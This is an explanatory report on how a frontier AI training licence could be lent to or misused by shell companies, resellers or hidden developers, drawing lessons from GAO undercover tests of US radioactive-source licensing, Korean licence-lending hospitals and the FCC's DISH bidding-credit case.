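# Licence lending, shell companies and binding a frontier AI licence to its real holder

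## How a valid licence can be presented by the wrong party

A frontier AI licence is a proposed official permission to carry out a training run above a set amount of computing. In a training run, a model learns from a large body of data. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months. Developers often rent those chips from cloud providers, companies that run data centres and sell time on the machines. Several proposals for governing AI would therefore require providers to see a developer's licence before supplying the chips.

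A provider can do this and still supply the wrong party. The company that shows the licence (the presenter) may not be the legal entity to which the regulator issued it (the holder). Or the presenter may be the holder, but working for a developer the regulator never examined. Licence lending means that a holder knowingly lets someone else act under its licence. Holder binding means the technical or legal measures that ensure only the holder can use a licence. No international licence of this kind exists, so the evidence on how lending works, and on which checks detect it, comes from older licences and from export controls.

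### What the licence would permit, and who would issue it

International proposals for controlling AI computing remain "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and they depend on technical mechanisms that nobody has yet built to the necessary standard. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) set out one of the fuller schemes in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, but say they do not assume that the political will or the institutions for it exist. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a full American system for tracking and licensing frontier hardware and training would probably need substantial new legislation.

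Proposed licensing schemes differ in what the licence covers. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for governments from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that a national regulator license any developer planning a run of more than 10^25 FLOP. (A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation such as a multiplication, and a run's size is usually measured by its total FLOP.) Large cloud providers and data centres would need a separate licence, whose conditions would include know-your-customer (KYC) checks to identify each customer, its owners and its purpose before and during service.

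Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, imagines regulators approving individual training runs, as they do rocket launches. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor the national regimes, and countries without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. Anthony Aguirre, in the essay *Keep the Future Human*, starts from American oversight and licensing under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, with the US government pressing other countries to take similar steps. Al Ramiah and colleagues leave open whether a national regulator or a treaty body would issue limited allowances of computing. An article in Lawfare describes a single licence that a developer would need before starting work and would keep only by meeting requirements throughout training and deployment.

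Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposed international agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*. They found that four would require approval before training, two would license developers or users, and two would require know-your-customer (KYC) checks by compute providers. Only the proposal by Miotti and colleagues has both prior approval and KYC. By their count, the other three that would require approval do not explicitly require compute providers to find out who is asking for the chips.

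*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for having the provider do the check. A provider controls the machines, can refuse a customer or cut one off, and already records each customer's usage for billing. Few customers ask for enough chips to train a frontier model, so a thorough check on each of those few is affordable. Regulators could tell providers to withhold computing above a threshold until the developer proves it has the necessary approval. Heim and colleagues compare this role to that of banks under money-laundering rules.

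Avin's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* shows an earlier version of the idea as a flow chart, in which a national regulator licenses high-risk models and the compute provider blocks developers through KYC. Among the threats the blueprint does not address, Avin lists malicious use by unknown actors with large resources, a description that fits a well-funded developer working under somebody else's licence.

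### Genuine, current, and presented by its holder

A provider checking a licence must establish whether it is genuine, whether it is current, and whether the presenter is its holder.

A genuine licence is one that the regulator issued and nobody has altered. Al Ramiah and colleagues call forgery a key risk for licences that chips would read, and they propose handling the issuer's keys securely and using licences that a machine can verify cryptographically. Preventing forgery is in principle the easy part, because a regulator can sign a digital licence and anyone can then check the signature.

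A licence is current if it is still in force and not used up. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) lists possession of a non-expired licence for certain computations among the rules that special security hardware could enforce. But a licence can stop being current before it expires. ControlAI's regulator could revoke a licence early, and the metered licence in *Keep the Future Human* runs out after a fixed amount of training. The holder of a licence for a single run could also show it to two providers in the same week, and each would find it in order. To prevent this, providers would need a shared register that records every use.

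A signature proves who issued a licence and a register shows whether it is still in force, but both checks give the same result whoever presents the licence. A chip that tests for possession cannot distinguish the holder from a borrower. To determine whether the presenter is the holder, the provider needs to know which company the presenter is, who owns it and whom it is working for. Cryptographic keys that only the holder should have can help, although a holder willing to lend its licence can also lend the key.

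A licence belongs to one legal entity, but a large firm may consist of dozens. An affiliate is a company tied to another by ownership or control, such as a subsidiary (which the other company owns) or a sister company (which has the same owner). The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain of ownership or control, and the beneficial owner is the individual who ultimately owns or controls a company. A shell company is a registered company with little or no business, staff or premises of its own. A front company deals in its own name while hiding the party it acts for. A company can be both a shell and a front, but a front may have real employees and sales, and a shell may not be hiding anyone.

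Egan and Heim (2023) make the most detailed proposal for checking identity, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. For customers above a computing threshold, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and a list of directors. It would also identify every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who has substantial control of the company or owns at least 25 percent of it, a definition taken from a US reporting rule. The provider would check this information against government registries, ask what the computing is for and, where relevant, look into any subletting.

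Egan and Heim still expect evasion. They warn that shell companies could obscure a customer's ultimate owners and that one entity could pose as several customers. They suggest that a government team run its own investigations and spot checks, which seems practical as long as so few companies want computing on this scale.

Heim and colleagues treat linking cloud accounts to real people and companies as unfinished work, and they list developer licensing among the things that depend on it. Their survey of what providers can observe shows that customers can fake much of the information about themselves, such as names, billing addresses and internet addresses, but can hardly alter the record of which chips they used and for how long. A provider therefore knows fairly precisely how much computing it has sold, but much less about who is using it.

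### One licence, four ways to misuse it

In an invented example, Company A holds a licence for one training run of 10^26 operations at provider P. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of that size would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips 90 days, assuming that the chips reach 34 percent of their peak speed. P's bill would therefore cover about 130 million chip-hours. If the licence is used as intended, A signs the contract, A's staff log in, A pays, and A keeps the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model.

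Suppose instead that the contract comes from B, a company with the same ultimate parent as A. P sees a genuine, current licence in A's name and a customer with a different name, perhaps at the same address and with the same parent paying the bill. P cannot tell whether the regulator ever assessed B, but may be tempted to overlook the mismatch because the two firms are related. In Belfield's account, the developer's case for approval would probably include details of its information security and its testing plans. B may have different staff and weaker security, or a second shareholder that A does not have.

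Now suppose the customer is F, a front company for D, a developer that the regulator has barred. D supplies the money and the training code and will collect the weights. F presents A's licence and a letter that describes F as A's contractor for the run. P sees incorporation papers, directors who appear on no sanctions list, and A's letterhead. P cannot see D, and it cannot tell from the letter whether A wrote it or whether A knows about D.

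A may also open the account itself and act as a reseller, a business that buys computing or model access and sells it on to its own customers. P compares the names on the licence and the contract, and they match. The payments come from A, and the chip-hours stay within the licence. But C, the company training a model, uses the chips through A's accounts. Heim and colleagues think that providers could probably recognise a large training run from signs such as power draw and network traffic, but those signs would look the same whether the run was A's or C's. Egan and Heim's question about subletting would reveal the arrangement if A answered truthfully.

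Subcontracted training, in which one company carries out a training run for another that receives the model or directs the work, is harder still to detect. A does the run at P with its own staff, then hands the weights to a client, E, which paid for them. The licence is genuine and current, and A is its holder. P cannot see the contract between A and E, or where the weights go once A has copied them out. P can measure the data leaving its data centre, but A would download a model of its own in the same way. P is also unlikely to be able to inspect the run, since providers do not normally read their customers' code and data, and some sell "confidential computing" services designed to make that technically impossible. Whether A has broken its licence depends on whether the regulator permitted it to train a model or only to train one for itself.

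These variations assume that P wants to know the truth. Heim and colleagues point out that many leading developers run their own data centres or have close financial ties to a provider, which gives the two sides unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting. For those cases they recommend outside scrutiny, including whistleblower schemes and perhaps direct inspection by the regulator.

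### What the holder knew

The right remedy depends on A's role. If someone has deceived or robbed A, for example by stealing its login or forging the letter that F presents, A has the same interest as the regulator in stopping the misuse and only needs to be told about it. P can telephone A on a number the regulator supplies, rather than the one in F's letter. The regulator can also alert A whenever anyone presents A's licence. If A objects, the regulator cancels the licence and issues a new one.

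None of this works if the holder consents to the lending, because A will confirm everything when P telephones. Evidence of lending has to come from elsewhere, such as who pays, whose staff log in and who ends up with the model. Employees may also report it, and Egan and Heim suggest financial rewards for those who report suspected violations. The penalty has to fall on A as well as on the borrower. The obvious penalty is losing the licence, but that will deter A only if the licence is worth more to A than the fee for lending it.

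Alternatively, A may have been a shell from the start. D registers a company, the company applies for a licence, and the regulator grants it. The presenter is now the licence holder, so it passes if P checks only the name on the licence. It also passes a cryptographic check, because the regulator has securely tied the licence to a company that exists only on paper. The error occurred when the licence was issued, so the main remedy is for the regulator to visit the premises, meet the staff, trace the money and identify the beneficial owner before granting anything. P can still help by watching for warning signs. Those Egan and Heim give for providers include unclear sources of funding and requests for far more computing than developers typically use for current leading models. If a newly registered company with six employees asks for 60,000 chips, P should call the regulator.

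### Ordinary reasons for acting through others

A blunt rule that only the legal entity named on the licence may sign, pay, log in and keep the model would stop a lot of ordinary business. Corporate groups often employ staff through one subsidiary and sign cloud contracts through another, for reasons of tax, liability or local law. A developer may hire a contractor to run the cluster because the contractor is better at it. A hospital group without the engineers to train a large model may pay a firm that has them, and would expect to receive the model. Resellers serve customers whom the large providers do not deal with directly.

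The KYC proposals leave room for such arrangements. Egan and Heim would have providers investigate subletting but do not ask them to forbid it. According to Heim and colleagues, the rules that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 extended the duty to identify customers to foreign resellers of American providers. A frontier AI licence could similarly list the affiliates and contractors through which A may act and the parties that may receive the weights. B could then sign the contract if the regulator had examined B. Giving the weights to E would be lawful if E were on the list and would otherwise breach the licence, though P would still have to learn that E existed.

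## Undercover tests of radioactive-material licences in the United States

Hospitals, builders and oil companies in the United States use devices that contain sealed radioactive material, which a terrorist could scatter with ordinary explosives in a dirty bomb. To possess the larger sources, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from one of the "agreement states", which have taken over this part of the NRC's work. The seller must check that the buyer has a licence, much as a cloud provider would under the AI proposals. In three investigations since 2006, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has used invented companies to try to get past these checks.

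Checks are stricter for larger quantities. The International Atomic Energy Agency sorts radioactive sources into five categories, based on the smallest amount of a material that can cause permanent injury. Category 3 runs from that amount to just under 10 times as much, category 2 from 10 to just under 1,000 times, and category 1 from 1,000 times upwards. Categories 4 and 5 cover smaller amounts, which are unlikely to injure anyone permanently. American rules reserve the heaviest security requirements for categories 1 and 2, and GAO's investigators kept every order below category 2.

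### 2007: a licence by post

Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007), in *Nuclear Security*, told a Senate subcommittee that GAO had incorporated two fake businesses, one in a state where NRC issues the licences and one in an agreement state. The investigators mailed almost identical applications in February 2007. Nine days later, an NRC examiner called to ask for corrections, including a promise that the company would return its machines to its office between jobs. The company had no office, but the investigators faxed the promise. The licence arrived about four weeks after they applied.

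The NRC's examiners had 12 screening criteria, such as searching for the company online or checking its registration with the state. An examiner who saw nothing suspicious could skip those steps and write "not applicable". Kutz and colleagues thought that a web search or a few telephone calls would have raised serious doubts. In the agreement state, the examiner said she would visit the office and storage facilities before granting a licence, and the investigators withdrew the application.

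According to Woodward (2017), in *Discussion of GAO Report on NRC's Materials Licensing Program*, the licence from NRC was genuine but covered only a category 4 quantity. The investigators altered it so that it seemed to allow unlimited purchases and faxed it to two suppliers, who both quoted prices and agreed to ship. One offered a volume discount on twice as many machines as the investigators had asked for. A representative of one supplier said that his company did not check licences with NRC. It looked for a copy of the front page and compared the order with the limit printed on the licence, but the investigators had removed that limit. Together the machines would have contained a category 3 quantity, though GAO did not buy them.

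NRC suspended this kind of licensing while it decided what to fix. In a statement that July, NRC (2007) promised that it would either visit new applicants or require them to come in and prove they were legitimate. It also called the risk small, comparing the radiation from such a bomb to a CAT scan of the chest and stomach. According to Government Executive's *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (2008), an independent panel saw a further weakness in NRC's published procedure, which had let GAO's team know every step NRC would take on the application.

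The main reform came in September 2008, when the NRC suspended its examiners' "good faith presumption" that applicants were honest. It told its regional offices to visit every unknown applicant before issuing a licence, using a 14-point checklist. Agreement states had to do the same from March 2009.

### 2016: three empty offices and two sellers

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes a test of those visits. Investigators invented three companies, two in agreement states and one in a state where NRC issues licences. For each company, they rented an empty unit in an office or industrial park and did nothing to make it look like a working business (some Chinese buyers of AI chips have also had empty offices). According to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*, GAO submitted the applications in the first half of 2015. Each was for a single source just below the category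 2 threshold. GAO designed the test so that an adequate visit would lead to a refusal.

Two of the three regulators refused to issue a licence. Officials at one asked detailed questions about the company's business and experience, and wanted a copy of its state business licence. The day after the visit, they rang to say that they could not verify the radiation safety officer's work history, which the investigators had made up. The second regulator wanted to see a secure storage container and warning signs before it would issue anything. Its officials also noticed that the drawings of the premises were wrong and that the unit had no garage door for moving the source to a truck.

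At the third company, the official accepted written and oral assurances that the company would build its facilities, hire qualified staff and set up secure storage once it had the licence, and handed the investigator the paper licence at the end of the visit. This regulator used a longer and more detailed application form than the other two, and its latest NRC review had found its performance satisfactory in every area. One of the regulators that refused had recently been under special oversight because of problems with its licensing staff. Three cases are too few to give a failure rate, but in this case the longer form and the good review did not prevent an official from issuing a licence on the basis of unverified promises.

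The company now had a real licence for a category 3 source. The investigators sent a copy to a seller, who signed a commitment to sell the source. They then altered the licence and approached another seller, who also agreed to sell them a category 3 source.

GAO does not give the amounts, so this example assumes that each source contained 9 units. The first seller saw a genuine licence and an order that matched it. Because 9 units is a category 3 quantity, rules that NRC had last updated in 1978 allowed the seller to rely on a copy of the licence. Those rules list several acceptable kinds of proof, and a seller has to contact the regulator only if the others are unavailable or it wants to double-check. The second seller also had an order for 9 units and a document that appeared to permit it, so each sale looked lawful on its own.

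The two purchases together, however, would have given the company 18 units, which is category 2. Before lawfully receiving that much, it would have had to show officials on site that it was ready to apply much stricter security, including 24-hour surveillance. Neither seller had reason to ask about this, because neither knew about the other's sale.

The second seller saw an altered licence, so the test does not prove that an unaltered one would have worked twice. It probably would have if the second order had also matched the licence, because a paper licence does not show what its holder has already bought.

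### 2022: a forged licence and a delivered parcel

For GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators set up shell companies, forged a licence and sent copies to two American sellers. Both sellers issued invoices, took payment and shipped a category 3 quantity. An investigator posing as the buyer's representative confirmed that each parcel had arrived and refused to accept it, so the shipper returned it. GAO did not try to buy category 1 or 2 quantities, because sellers of those must check the licence with the regulator.

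The investigators also approached sellers abroad, hoping to test American customs controls. One was ready to supply them but first contacted the agreement state named on the licence. The state recognised the forgery and called the FBI, which contacted GAO, and GAO dropped the purchase. American rules did not require the seller to make this check, which lost it the sale. This is only one case, but asking the issuer exposed a forgery that two other sellers had accepted on the strength of a paper copy.

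### What an online check with the issuer cures

The NRC has had an online License Verification System since May 2013. It draws on a database of licences and on the National Source Tracking System, which records each transfer of a category 1 or 2 source. A seller can use it to confirm that a licence is valid, that it covers the type and quantity ordered, and that the buyer's recorded stock does not exceed its limit. If the buyer is over its limit, the seller gets an error message with an instruction to contact the regulator. Sellers of category 1 and 2 quantities must either use this system or contact the regulator directly.

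GAO's tests involved three faults, and the online check deals fully with only one, the use of altered or forged documents. It exposes them because the seller sees the issuer's own record instead of the buyer's copy. However, GAO warned that a restricted version of its 2022 report contained information that could make NRC's planned checks less effective if NRC did not address it.

A licence issued to a shell company passes a check with the issuer, which would have confirmed the 2007 and 2016 licences because it had granted them. Scrutiny before issue is what stops a shell, such as the site visits that ended three of the five applications GAO made in those two tests.

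The online system can catch a buyer who uses one licence with several sellers if the sources are category 1 or 2, because it records what the buyer already holds. It could not have added up the two sources in the 2016 test, because NRC does not track category 3 sources. In 2022, 30 of the 39 agreement states still did not enter category 3 licences in NRC's database, so a seller could not look up one of those licences online and had to telephone to check it.

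### Why sellers can still rely on paper

After the 2016 test, NRC wrote to the agreement states about the importance of scrutiny before licensing and gave officials more training. In 2019 it issued guidance requiring an in-person visit to every unknown applicant, including those seeking category 3 quantities. GAO eventually accepted this as meeting its recommendation on visits. GAO's other two recommendations, that NRC track category 3 sources and make their sellers check with the regulator, remain open.

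The commissioners who head NRC had already split two to two in 2009 on whether to track category 3 sources. They later agreed with NRC's staff not to track them, and not to add security rules to prevent buyers from accumulating a category 2 quantity. But in December 2021 they ordered a draft rule on seller checks.

When GAO published its 2022 results, it urged NRC to require the checks immediately. NRC agreed that sellers should check, but said it lacked a sufficient basis for an immediate order and preferred the normal process, with public comment. It argued that GAO had looked at the consequences of a dirty bomb without weighing how likely an attack was, what attackers could do and what protections already existed. GAO replied that NRC counted only prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation. GAO estimated that a dirty bomb with a category 3 quantity of material could cause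 hundreds of deaths during evacuation and billions of dollars in damage. It cited a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that involved less than a category 3 quantity and cost $156 million.

In December 2022, NRC staff sent the commissioners a draft rule that would have required sellers of category 3 quantities to verify each licence online or with the issuer. The commissioners again tied two to two in March 2024, and a notice in the Federal Register (2024) ended work on the rule that April. According to a later GAO report, also titled *Preventing a Dirty Bomb*, NRC had not carried out 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made to it since 2012.

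As of March 2026, GAO had recorded no further action on seller checks. NRC had planned to finish testing QR codes and other security features for its licence documents by the end of September 2025. It postponed that work so that it could modernise the License Verification System, and now expects to finish in early 2027.

Meanwhile, NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) proposes loosening other rules, including by dropping the requirement to check weekly that category 2 material is still there. The changes it lists do not affect licence verification. The final version is due on 31 March 2027, according to a timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

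Morgan Lewis' *Material Changes* (2026) summarises a second proposal, which would let users of portable gauges and some other devices register with NRC instead of applying for individual licences. These users would still be inspected, but GAO's 2016 report describes inspections as taking place after a company has its material, whereas the visits that stopped the invented companies came before.

### The same checks on A and P

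In the earlier example, Company A shows provider P a licence for one training run of 10^26 operations. If the barred developer D had set up A as a shell, a site visit before licensing could have exposed it. But the inspector would have less to look at than in a radiation case, because a developer that rents its chips needs no storage container or loading door, and a real one may occupy an ordinary office. The questions that exposed GAO's investigators would apply better to AI developers: whether the named staff have the careers they describe, and what business the company has done before.

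Calling the issuer or checking a digital signature would reveal that someone had changed 10^26 to 10^27 on the licence or had invented the whole document. But P could learn that A had already used the licence at a second provider, Q, only from a shared record of uses.

Reporting delays would matter less for computing than for a radioactive source. The American tracking system gives companies until the end of the next business day to report a transfer, and a buyer may have the source by then. A training run of this size takes about 90 days, so Q could still stop it if the entry from P arrived a day late.

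The treatment of category 3 points to a harder problem for AI licensing. Under a threshold of 10^25 operations, like the one ControlAI proposes, a developer could buy 9 × 10^24 operations from each of two providers without showing a licence to either. It could start training at one, then copy the unfinished model to the other and continue there, for a total of 1.8 × 10^25 operations. A record that listed only uses of licences would contain neither purchase. To catch this, providers would have to report large purchases well below the licensing threshold, and someone would have to add them up by beneficial owner, since the developer could buy through two shell companies.

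None of these checks would expose A if it were a real developer lending its licence to D for a single run. GAO's investigators always had to invent or deceive somebody, and never tried paying a genuine holder for the use of its licence.

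## Licence holders who rent out their name: Korean hospitals and US radio spectrum

In South Korea, investors pay doctors for the use of their licences so often that the national health insurer keeps a running total. An investor who is not a doctor hires one, opens a hospital in the doctor's name and takes the profits. The doctor's licence is real, and the doctor will confirm this to anyone who asks. The US radio regulator faced a related problem when two tiny companies, backed by a very large one, claimed a discount meant for small businesses. The two companies did not hide their backer, so the regulator could read their contracts and decide who really controlled them.

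### Hospitals behind a hired doctor

Article 33(2) of South Korea's Medical Service Act, which the Supreme Court (2026) recently applied, bars unqualified people from opening a medical institution. Doctors and some organisations, including non-profit corporations, may open one. Only pharmacists may open pharmacies. Asia Business Daily's *Gyeonggi-do Launches Intensive Investigation into Office-Managed Hospitals Undermining Finances and Public Health* gives the usual complaint that hospitals evading the ban try to raise profits by employing as few medical staff as possible, treating patients excessively and bringing in fake patients.

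In the simplest arrangement, the investor puts up the money and the doctor registers the hospital. The hospital bills the National Health Insurance Service (NHIS), the public insurer. The doctor draws a salary and the investor keeps the rest. Koreans call such a hospital an "office-manager hospital" and a pharmacy run the same way a "licence-lending pharmacy".

Other investors use a corporation. In a case that reached Korea's Supreme Court (2023), prosecutors said that a defendant with no medical licence had obtained permission to set up a medical corporation, had become its chairman, and had registered a hospital in its name and hired the doctors. This resembles a shell company obtaining a frontier AI licence for a hidden owner, except that the chairman's name was on the documents.

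To find the real operator, Korean courts have asked who took the lead in funding the hospital, hiring its staff and making its decisions, and who took the profit. The name on the registration is little help, since the doctor was hired to supply it. Investigators have also begun to look past the lent name at how a hospital runs, according to a law firm's column in iNews24, *Broker-Owned Hospitals, Administrative Dispositions More Fearsome Than Clawbacks* (2026). The column warns doctors to be careful if they open a hospital jointly or use an outside management company.

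The 2023 case shows how such a test can go wrong. The lower court had treated the medical corporation as a sham because the defendant had faked part of the assets paid into it, it overpaid its officers and staff, and its directors and auditors hardly did their jobs. The Supreme Court quashed that judgment and sent the case back. Min's *A Legal Study of Mergers and Acquisitions of Medical Corporations* describes the ruling as the end of the "who took the lead" test for these corporations. Korean law allows people who are not doctors to open hospitals through a medical corporation, so having one of them in charge cannot by itself prove a crime.

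### What Korea has recovered

From 2009 to 2025, NHIS ordered 1,805 illegally opened hospitals, clinics and pharmacies to repay 2.92 trillion won (roughly $2 billion). It collected 256.3 billion won, or 8.79 percent, as Lee Tae-hyung (2026) reports in *Medical Community Resists Special Police for the Health Insurer*. These figures cover only the cases investigators found, and nobody knows how many they missed.

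The recovery rate rose from 10 percent in 2023 to 13.15 percent in 2025, according to Lee Yoon (2026), *Investigations of Office-Manager Hospitals Average 11.9 Months*. Pharmacies have a lower overall recovery rate than hospitals, at 7.49 percent.

Much of the trouble is that police investigations are slow. NHIS can make administrative inquiries, but these are poor at uncovering hidden owners and tracing money, so it refers suspected cases to the police. Between 2021 and 2025 it referred 1,263 institutions. The investigations took 11.9 months on average, and 38.6 percent lasted a year or more. NHIS says the police prioritise violent and drug crime and have too few people who understand medicine. NHIS has little power to withhold payments before the police formally notify it. Until then, the hospital can keep billing, and its owner has time to close it or sell the assets.

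Korean law can hold both the formal operator and the real one liable. In the 2026 Supreme Court case, NHIS had demanded money from a medical corporation that ran a long-term care hospital and from the chairman who really operated it. The court dismissed both their appeals and sent back the part NHIS had lost. The law firm Shin & Kim describes a tax ruling from July 2026 in which a hospital's formal operator still owed the tax, although an outsider had taken its profits for years. But a salaried doctor is unlikely to be able to repay years of a hospital's billings.

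In the autumn of 2025, NHIS accepted voluntary reports for two months and offered to reduce repayments for those who came forward, according to Asia Business Daily's *Voluntary Reports of Office Manager Hospitals and License-Rented Pharmacies Accepted*. That December, the government also raised the maximum reward for reporting false insurance claims from 2 billion to 3 billion won, according to the health ministry's *Health and Welfare News*. Both measures are aimed at people who already know about the arrangement, which makes sense when the paperwork is in order and inspectors can't detect the arrangement from it.

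NHIS also wants its own police powers to search premises and trace bank accounts. It predicts that investigations would then take no more than three months and that the change would save up to 179.8 billion won a year. The savings estimate looks optimistic because it is more than NHIS ordered to be repaid in any year from 2023 to 2025. It could be right only if faster investigations also stopped or deterred a lot of fraud that NHIS does not catch today.

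The Korean Medical Association objects that the powers would upset what should be an equal relationship between insurer and provider, and says that coercive NHIS inquiries have already led to suicides, according to Asia Business Daily's *1717 Illegal Institutions Detected from 2009 to 2023*. The Korean Hospital Association also objects, saying that the health ministry and local governments already have investigative powers and should use them better, as reported in Seoul Shinmun's *An Insurer, and an Investigating Agency Too?* (2026). Jung (2026), in *Regarding the NHIS Special Judicial Police Act*, supports the bill but notes concern about prosecutors soon losing their authority over such investigators.

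NHIS has offered to limit its investigators to illegally opened institutions, put them under ministry supervision and have outside experts review cases. A parliamentary subcommittee passed the bill in November 2026 but told NHIS to add safeguards against abuse (Edaily, *Bill on Special Police for Health Insurer Passes Subcommittee*, 2026). The bill was still before the Legislation and Judiciary Committee at the end of that month (Shin, *Office-Manager Hospitals Leak 2.9 Trillion Won in Premiums*, 2026).

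### Six questions about a radio company

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctions licences to use parts of the radio spectrum. It gives small businesses "bidding credits", which are discounts on their winning bids. In an auction that ran from November 2014 to January 2015, a company with average annual revenues of $15 million or less could claim 25 percent off. To stop large companies from bidding through small ones, the FCC counts the revenues of anyone who controls the bidder, formally or in practice.

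Formal control is fairly easy to establish from share registers and voting rights (ownership percentages raise problems of their own, which a later section takes up). For control in practice, the FCC uses six questions from a 1963 decision called *Intermountain Microwave*. Pillard (2017), in *SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission*, sets them out:

1. Who controls the company's daily operations?
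2. Who employs, supervises and dismisses its staff?
3. Does the company have unfettered use of its facilities and equipment?
4. Who covers its expenses, including operating costs?
5. Who receives its revenues and profits?
6. Who makes and carries out its policy decisions?

The FCC weighs the answers together, case by case. It has never drawn a clear line between influence and control.

### Northstar, SNR and DISH

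SNR Wireless was formed 14 days before the auction's application deadline, and Northstar Wireless 8 days before. Neither had officers, directors or revenue when it applied. DISH Network, a telecommunications company with annual revenues of more than $13 billion, held an indirect 85 percent stake in each and supplied about 98 percent of the money for their winning bids.

Together they won 702 of the 1,614 licences, for $13.3 billion. They then claimed about $3.3 billion in bidding credits. Next TV's *Court Won't Reverse FCC Call That Dish Controlled AWS-3 Bidders* reports $1.9 billion for Northstar and $1.4 billion for SNR. Rival bidders and non-profit groups objected once the detailed applications became public.

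The contracts contained clauses stating that the small companies were in charge. The FCC set these against the more specific terms and found DISH in control on all six counts:

- **Operations.** DISH would build and run both networks. To replace it, the companies had to prove a serious breach of contract in arbitration, or give 12 months' notice and repay billions of dollars at a higher interest rate.
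- **Staff.** Neither company could pay anyone more than $200,000 a year without DISH's permission, and their budgets were too small to hire people who could oversee DISH's work.
- **Equipment.** Their networks had to be compatible with DISH's technology, which DISH had not yet chosen.
- **Expenses.** Neither could borrow more than $25 million from anyone else, a trivial sum beside the cost of a national network.
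- **Profits.** The contracts divided these by ownership share, but the companies had to repay DISH's loans first.
- **Policy.** DISH decided such things as when they could build, when they could sell and how they would bid.

The loans fell due after seven years, and the companies were unlikely to have earned enough by then to repay them. At the end of the fifth year, however, each company had 30 days in which it could make DISH buy it at a guaranteed return. After five years, FCC rules also let a small business sell to a large one without paying a penalty. The FCC concluded that the owners would almost certainly sell.

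In August 2015 the FCC refused the bidding credits. It still let the companies buy the licences at full price, because they had disclosed their relationship with DISH and it saw no reason to find that they had lacked candour. They bought some and defaulted on the rest, which cost them about $516 million in interim payments.

The companies appealed, describing DISH's stake as non-controlling. They pointed out that FCC staff had granted credits to two earlier bidders, Denali Spectrum and Salmon PCS, whose contracts they considered similar. In 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that those unexplained, one-word approvals did not bind the FCC. It upheld the finding of control, though it called part of the reasoning about equipment "relatively thin", since small networks usually have to be compatible with a larger partner's technology. But it held that the FCC had not warned the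 companies that they would get no chance to fix their contracts, and ordered it to give them that chance.

Northstar and SNR came back in 2018 with new terms that ended DISH's management role, removed the limit on salaries, cut the debt and added a second opportunity to sell. DISH nevertheless kept a veto over significant borrowing and gained a new one over leasing out the spectrum, according to Millett (2022) in *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission*. The companies' own expert had named leasing as a way for them to become independent. The FCC refused the credits again in 2020, and the court upheld that decision in June 2022.

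The Wetmachine blog post *So What's This "Designated Entity" Thing* argues that DISH did not break the rules and that the credits were in line with those at other auctions as a share of revenue. Later events do fit the FCC's prediction about a sale. By the end of 2020 DISH had acquired all but 3 percent of Northstar's common shares, and in 2021 SNR's owners used their right to sell. Losing $3.3 billion in discounts may have given the owners another reason to sell, though.

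### Five questions about a training run

Suppose Company A, a real developer with a licence for a run of 10^26 operations, lends it to the barred developer D for a fee of $10 million. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run's 130 million chip-hours cost $260 million. D sends A $270 million, and A signs the contract with provider P and pays the bill, so P sees only A's name.

The Korean and American tests suggest asking who pays, who directs the engineers, who can stop the run, who receives the weights and who bears the loss if the run fails. Comparing the loan to D with an honest joint venture can show whether these questions would also catch innocent parties. Suppose that A and a hospital group, H, train a medical model together. H has patient records and money but cannot train a model by itself.

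| Question | A lends its licence to D | A and H train a model together |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | D, through A | H pays 80 percent, A 20 percent |
| Who directs the engineers? | D | A |
| Who can stop the run? | D. If A stopped it, A would owe D the cost | A at any time. H can refuse to exceed the budget |
| Who receives the weights? | D | Both |
| Who bears the loss? | D. A keeps its fee | H bears 80 percent, A 20 percent |

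A checker who looked mainly at the money would raise a false alarm about H, which pays for most of the run and would lose the most if it failed. The FCC's 1998 *Baker Creek* decision partly addresses this problem by listing matters on which an investor may normally have a say without being in control, such as large expenditures, significant debt, the sale of major assets and the pay of senior managers. H's right to refuse to exceed the budget would easily fit on such a list. DISH had several of these protections too, but together with its other powers they left the small companies unable to do much without its consent.

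So it matters whether A could go against the other party's wishes and survive. If A's engineers saw signs of a dangerous ability halfway through the joint run, they could stop the run, and A would lose its share of the money spent so far. If A stopped D's run at the same point, it would owe D around $130 million. Even if a contract gives A "full authority" over safety, a debt of that size would make the authority hard to use.

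How much each question counts should depend on the licence's purpose. Korea wants to keep profit-seeking investors out of hospitals, so it matters a great deal who takes the profit. The FCC's discount is for small businesses, so it matters who funds the bid. A frontier AI licence would rest largely on the regulator's view of a developer's security and testing, so the most important questions should be who directs the engineers, who can stop the run and who holds the model weights. Outside money should be a reason to ask more questions rather than to refuse a licence.

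On that view, H's copy of the weights is a genuine concern even though the venture is honest. The regulator has examined A's security but not H's, and somebody could steal the model from H. The remedy is to examine H and name it on the licence, or to let H use the model while A keeps the weights. (Subcontracted training, which a later section takes up, is harder to judge.)

A and D would write their contract to show A in control, as the lawyers for SNR and Northstar did for their clients when they included clauses about control. A regulator would therefore have to compare the contract with what people actually do. It could check whose staff approve changes to the run, and ask A's engineers why they chose the training data and what they did when something went wrong. Engineers who were only carrying out D's instructions would find some of this hard to explain.

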